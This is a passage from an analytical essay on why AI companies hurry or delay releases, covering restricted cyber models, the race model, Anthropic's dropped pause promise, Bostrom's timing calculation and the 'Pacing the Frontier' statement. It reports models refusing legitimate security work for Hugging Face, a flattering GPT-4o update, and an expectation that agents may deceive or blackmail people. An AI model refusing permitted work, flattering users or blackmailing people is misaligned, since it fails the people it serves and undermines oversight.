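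The US government also reviewed Astra, but the public learned almost nothing from the review. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that the company had completed its "standard testing process" with the government. He declined to explain what that process was.

### Who gets the restricted models

Restricted access tends to favour large companies. Most of Glasswing's launch partners were among the world's biggest technology firms, and they could repair their products with a tool that smaller competitors could not use. OpenAI would not name all of Astra's first testers. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards selling AI for cyberdefence as a critical source of revenue, so it has a commercial reason to offer the strongest functions as a special service.

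The best argument for starting with these firms is that billions of people use their software, so a repaired flaw in Windows or an iPhone protects people who have never heard of Mythos. Anthropic has also widened access, expanding Glasswing beyond its first 50 or so partners in June (Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). In October it opened three levels of access to security professionals who qualify, and Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced free scans for open-source projects.

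Safeguards meant to stop attackers can also block defenders. When Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to deal with the July attack against it, the models refused, and the company turned to a Chinese model that anyone can download. OpenAI expects Astra to refuse some legitimate security work as well. A faster way to approve defenders during an emergency would reduce this problem without giving everyone the restricted functions.

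### How long a head start lasts

Rivals can soon make a restriction pointless by matching the restricted model. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, was the second model to complete one of the UK institute's simulated cyberattacks. The institute took this as a sign that recent gains were not limited to one company. Anthropic had said from the start that it expected others to catch up.

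If competitors are close behind, a company that holds back a model gives up sales and gives defenders only a few more months. Those months can still help. In May, Anthropic reported that a serious flaw found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, so an organisation with enough engineers could repair a great deal before rivals caught up. A volunteer with hundreds of reports to read could repair much less in that time. A patch also protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw in the old version.

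Competition also affects the company that holds back. On the day of Astra's release, Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI as striving to regain the initiative. Competition did not stop OpenAI from accepting a delay of several weeks, but it may help explain why Apollo got three days rather than three weeks.

### Companies as their own judges

OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework, ran most of the tests, chose the safeguards and decided they were good enough. It based that decision on an internal report, and the public saw only a summary. Schneier made a similar complaint about Glasswing, which he thought asked outsiders to "trust us" about flaws they couldn't examine.

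Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full description of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Anthropic's partial solution is to publish a hash for each flaw it reports or plans to report. A hash is a string of characters calculated from the flaw's details that doesn't reveal them. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that they haven't changed. But outsiders can't tell from a hash whether a flaw is serious or whether Anthropic reported it promptly. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some of November's totals were lower than October's because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates, which outsiders could not have discovered from the hashes alone.

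OpenAI was not lenient in rating Astra's danger. It chose the highest rating, although Irregular's tests, in which no attack on a fully protected target succeeded, might have supported a lower one. A company has more reason to be lenient when it decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, because that decision determines when it can start selling the model. An outside body with access to the internal report could have independently judged whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient. The US government may have done so, but while its review is secret, nobody else can tell how demanding it was.

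## What drives the urgency in AI deployment

A company that judges its own safeguards also decides how long to spend on them, and that depends partly on what could happen if it waits. It might lose customers to a competitor or have expensive computers sitting idle. Its government may fear falling behind another country, and patients may die before AI helps to find a cure. These pressures need different remedies. An agreement between companies could reduce the fear of losing customers, but it wouldn't help patients who are waiting for a cure.

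### A model of the race

Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to cut preparation because the others might arrive first. Boeing came under this pressure when Airbus put new engines on the A320. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the same pressure in AI.

In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and only the first one matters. Each team has an ability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the precautions the losers took.

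The outcome depends on two other numbers:

- **μ** is the range of ability. Each team's ability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. If μ is small, a team can gain a lot by dropping precautions.
- **e** is the hostility between teams. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the others, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

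Suppose there are two teams and neither knows how able either of them is. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it x/2 on average. The gain and the cost balance when se/μ = 1/2, so each team chooses

s = μ/(2e)

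If μ and e are both 1, two competing teams would each take half of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster would be 50 per cent. With n teams, each would take 1/n of the precautions, so five teams would each take only a fifth, and the chance of disaster would be 80 per cent.

If everyone's ability is public and the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can overtake a leader with safety s only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Winning would be worth s − Δ to the second team, and losing is worth s(1 − e). It does not try if the leader's safety is Δ/e or lower, so Δ/e is the highest safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With e at 1, a leader who is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety of 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

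The table gives the average chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in all of these cases. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams compete.

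The surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by taking risks, and a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to take risks too. But secrecy is not always safer. AI companies already know a good deal about their own models, and when hostility is moderate, two teams that know only their own ability are safer if they publish it. Secrecy can also make it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

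The model exaggerates the pressure behind an ordinary product launch. Several AI companies sell similar chatbots, and a company that launches second can still do well. A company may also avoid shortcuts because an accident would set it back, as the grounding of the 737 MAX set back Boeing. The evidence that deadlines hurry AI releases is also mixed. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's conference, but no known deadline explains the update that made GPT-4o flattering or the release of Grok's image editing.

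The model fits better if AI learns to do AI research, because the first company to automate that work might gain a lead that others can't close. No company has fully automated it yet. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). But people had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that took its AI agents four to eight hours.

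### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic has given the clearest evidence that rivalry affects a company's safety policy. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

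Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. The policy lists what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do, and separately what the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry list if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

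In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons:

- **Unclear tests:** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk of helping someone build a weapon was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either.
- **Politics:** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and their attention had shifted to competitiveness and growth.
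- **Standards no company can meet alone:** The research institute RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and thought it would probably need help from national security agencies.

Competition explains only part of this, since unclear tests would be a problem even for a company with no rivals. But Anthropic mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

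Anthropic admits that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and less careful rivals carry on, had not yet arisen. It therefore gave up the promise before it had to pause. Its argument also depends on being more careful than its rivals. In the race model, where all teams are alike, a team that drops out makes everyone safer. With μ and e at 1 and nobody's ability known, going from three teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 67 to 50 per cent. Anthropic may well be more careful than its competitors, but each of them can believe the same about itself.

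Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are as good. The first promise matches the race model, in which a bigger lead allows more safety. But Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that no competitor was about to catch up.

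Six weeks after dropping the promise, Anthropic still held back Claude Mythos, and in August OpenAI slowed its work on Astra. Companies therefore have some room to wait despite their rivalry, at least for a few weeks or when a model poses an obvious danger.

### Money

AI companies commit to paying for computers years ahead and count on future models to cover the cost. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that the company sought far more computing power than it had first planned because it saw no other way to stay at the forefront.

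In November 2025 Sam Altman put OpenAI's spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. He expected annualized revenue of a little over $20 billion by the end of that year. Spread evenly, the commitments come to $175 billion a year, almost nine times that revenue. Revenue may grow quickly, and a company can renegotiate some contracts. But a company with such large bills needs each new model to bring in customers, and if a release is delayed, it keeps paying for computers without the extra sales.

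A planned share sale can add to the pressure. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for a listing that might value it at up to $1 trillion. A company seeking that valuation has good reason to show fast growth. A listing can also encourage caution, because a public company has to disclose serious risks and investors can sue if it hides them.

Frequent releases leave little time for slow tests. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help with dangerous biology, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. In July 2026 Micah Carroll, who works on the risks of misbehaving models at OpenAI, expected models with significantly more serious consequences "every couple of weeks".

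Money and rivalry reinforce each other. A company that delays a launch might permanently lose customers to competitors, whereas without competitors it could still win most of them later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap" in a January 2026 essay, according to Quartz. The evidence that a company rushed a particular AI release for money is mostly circumstantial. Nobody has published internal documents like those that showed Boeing avoiding changes to the MAX because of their cost.

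### The argument that China will not pause

In May 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Two months later the White House published its AI plan, titled *Winning the Race*. Amodei's January essay made a more cautious version of the argument, which Semafor summarises as democracies needing to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

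There is good evidence that China wants AI to spread quickly. In August 2025 its government set a target of more than 70 per cent take-up of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Chinese companies also publish strong models that anyone can download, such as the one Hugging Face used against the July cyberattack. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to check whether another country has secretly broken an agreement to slow down.

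But China might accept some limits, because its government has shown that it will restrict AI when it sees a reason to. Since August 2023 it has required a security assessment before companies offer many kinds of generative AI to the public. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither example proves that China would slow its research, since the assessments are largely about political content and both sides gave up very little in the nuclear statement.

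In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers can train their models on American models' answers, a technique called distillation, and can steal American methods. With weaker American models to copy, Chinese developers would improve more slowly.

How much an American pause would slow Chinese companies depends on how much they rely on copying American models. Suppose they are six months behind. During a pause, the American lead would last a year if half of their progress comes from copying, and six months if none does. The argument therefore supports a short pause better than a long one, and it depends most on the share of progress that comes from copying, which is very uncertain.

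Competition with China is also a weak reason to hurry a public release. A government that fears Chinese AI needs its country's companies to develop strong models and its agencies to use them, but it gains little from a chatbot going on sale two weeks early. It even has a reason to prefer delay, because rivals can train their own models on a model's answers, a method called distillation, only once they have access to it.

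### The atomic bomb after November 1944

Removing a feared rival doesn't always slow a project. American and British scientists began work on the atomic bomb largely because they feared Germany would build one first. In late November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. The mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany was nowhere near making a bomb. The Americans kept going and tested their own in July 1945.

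Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, left the project at the end of 1944 when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He is the only scientist known to have left for this reason. In a 1985 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Rotblat recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. Most often, they had stayed because they were curious whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but worried about their careers.

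The project's leaders had further reasons to continue. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the office that coordinated American war production, warned President Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that failure would bring relentless investigation. Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

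The comparison is imperfect because the war with Japan was still killing large numbers of people, which gave officials a strong reason to continue that was unrelated to Germany. Because of secrecy, few of the project's workers also knew what Alsos had found. But the original reason for the hurry was gone, and other reasons had replaced it.

The same could happen with AI. If China agreed to slow down, American companies would still be competing with one another and paying for their computers. An agreement between companies would not remove researchers' curiosity or the hope of medical breakthroughs.

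### The people who would die waiting

Some reasons for speed would remain even if one careful organisation controlled all AI. About 170,000 people die every day. If AI could prevent one death in ten, each year's delay in reaching that point would mean about 6.2 million more deaths. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

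The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped write the race model, took this argument furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and considers only what would be best for people alive today.

Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and people live for about another 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a chance x of disaster, an immediate launch lengthens the average life if

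(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any x below about 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

This first calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then allows for a delay in which researchers make the technology safer. Call the current chance of disaster p, and let k be the yearly rate at which research reduces it. Before the launch, people die at a yearly rate m, which is 1/40, and after a successful launch at a rate M, which is 1/1,400. His assumptions imply that waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

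kp > m(1 − p) − M

The left side is the danger that research removes. The right side is roughly the loss from people who die while waiting and would otherwise have lived to benefit. If research cuts the danger by 10 per cent a year, the two sides are equal when p, the chance that launching kills everyone, is about 19 per cent. Under the model, that is the best time to launch. If research halves the danger every year, the best time is when p has fallen to about 3 per cent.

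These are some of the delays given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Chance of disaster at the start | No safety progress | Danger falls 10% a year | Danger falls 50% a year | Danger falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 6.8 months | 8.2 months |
| 20% | None | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | None | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

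The most important objection is that the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom acknowledges this and notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delays lower the risk of extinction. Anyone who gives future people much weight will therefore reject a 19 per cent chance of disaster.

The recommended delay also depends on how much people value their own distant future. If they value each later year 3 per cent less than the one before, and life after the launch is no better than life now, the second delay in the 20 per cent row rises from about eight months to 2.6 years. With a 50 per cent chance of disaster and no safety progress, the recommendation changes from launching immediately to never launching.

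Another weakness of the comparison with surgery is that patients decide for themselves whether to accept the risk of an operation, whereas a developer who launched superintelligence would decide for the whole world. As Bostrom points out, old and sick people would gain more from an early launch than young and healthy people, so even people who care only about themselves would disagree about when to launch.

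A short delay may also cause fewer deaths than one would estimate from the daily death toll. New treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients, so Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of this level would cut death rates quickly.

Even so, he usually recommends a pause. In many of the cases he considers, he thinks developers should move quickly until they can build such a system, then wait a few months or years before using it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety researchers would learn fastest when they could study the real system. Gan's model mostly favoured pausing early, because it makes different assumptions about when safety research is most useful.

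Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Research might move to less careful countries, or computers and methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced in one sudden jump when it ended. These are good objections to a badly designed pause, but weaker ones to a company spending another month testing its own product.

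### Defence against dangerous AI

Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI. Models are becoming better than people at hacking computer systems, and he expects some agents to pursue their own aims by tricking or blackmailing people. Defenders will need capable AI to secure power grids and other infrastructure, stop hostile agents as they act, and invent new kinds of protection.

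This argument is partly persuasive, because without Project Glasswing, attackers might have been the first to find many of the flaws its partners repaired.

But the need for defence is a stronger argument for giving defenders the current models than for training the next ones as fast as possible. Pachocki himself thinks there is only a short time to use the best available models to protect critical systems. Open-source maintainers already can't keep up with the flaws that AI finds. A stronger model that found more flaws would add to their backlog, though one that could write and check reliable fixes might reduce it.

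The argument also holds only if the defensive AI does what its makers want, and the July attack on Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that it will. If developers train smarter models faster than they learn to control them, the defences could become a danger too.

Much of the threat comes from the companies' own progress. If they all slowed down under an agreement, attackers would also have to wait longer for stronger models. Defenders would still have to guard against models that anyone can already download and against developers who ignored the agreement. Pachocki accepts that the defence argument has limits and warns that it must not become an "excuse for recklessness".

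### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone can understand or control it. Society may need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. The employees therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

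More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, and the total later reached 1,386. They included Amodei and Pachocki, as well as:

- Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer
- Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind
- Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI
- John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines
- Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence

Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

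Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the statement as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. It contains no call to slow down yet, and no speed limit, date, or criteria for what evidence should trigger a slowdown. It is easy to sign because it commits no company to giving anything up. Some signatories wanted more. Schulman hoped that companies would start designing the tools without waiting for the government, and Leo Gao of OpenAI called for coordination to slow the race.

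The statement is useful evidence about race dynamics because it comes from people inside the companies, many of them senior. But they also have a reason to blame competition, since doing so makes their own choices look unavoidable.

Pachocki went further in his essay on 6 September, three days after OpenAI released Astra. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". He expects voluntary slowdowns to become common, and wants governments or independent auditors to enforce safety standards that every developer must meet before continuing. Yet he says OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the front. Much like a team in the race model, OpenAI would prefer everyone to go more slowly but is unwilling to fall behind while the others keep going.

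Amodei called for a slowdown the same month. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. By 2026 he believed that one or two more years of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
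2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to check that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The second is harder because competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so Amodei thinks some forms of coordination would need government support.

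### Whose interests a slowdown serves

A slowdown could benefit the companies that call for one by preserving their lead over newcomers. Rules that require expensive audits are also easier for rich companies to meet. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. Quartz wrote that his January essay, which also described the dangers of AI, could be read as a "positioning statement".

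A proposal can be right even if it benefits the company making it, so the best test is how much the company would have to give up. The July statement required its signatories' employers to give up almost nothing. Anthropic would give up more by accepting Amodei's evaluators, because outsiders could report behaviour that the company would rather keep private. Leading companies would give up the most under a binding limit on the pace of progress, if it applied to them and not only to companies trying to catch up.

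China called the pacing proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, published on 14 September. China has some reason to be suspicious. The July statement asks the US government to support the effort, and Amodei favours limits on selling advanced chips to China and wants democracies to agree among themselves first. To Chinese officials, a slowdown on those terms could look like a way to preserve America's lead. Their criticism shows that they distrust this proposal, but not how they would respond to one with equal limits and inspections on both sides.

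By December 2026, the main change was that the proposals had become more specific. US Representative Josh Gottheimer had backed the July statement within a week and called for mandatory rules (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

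*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists those principles, which include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to stop AI from completely taking over its own development. The July statement had asked only for tools for slowing down. Four months later, the head of a leading AI company proposed a legal limit on how fast his own industry could go.
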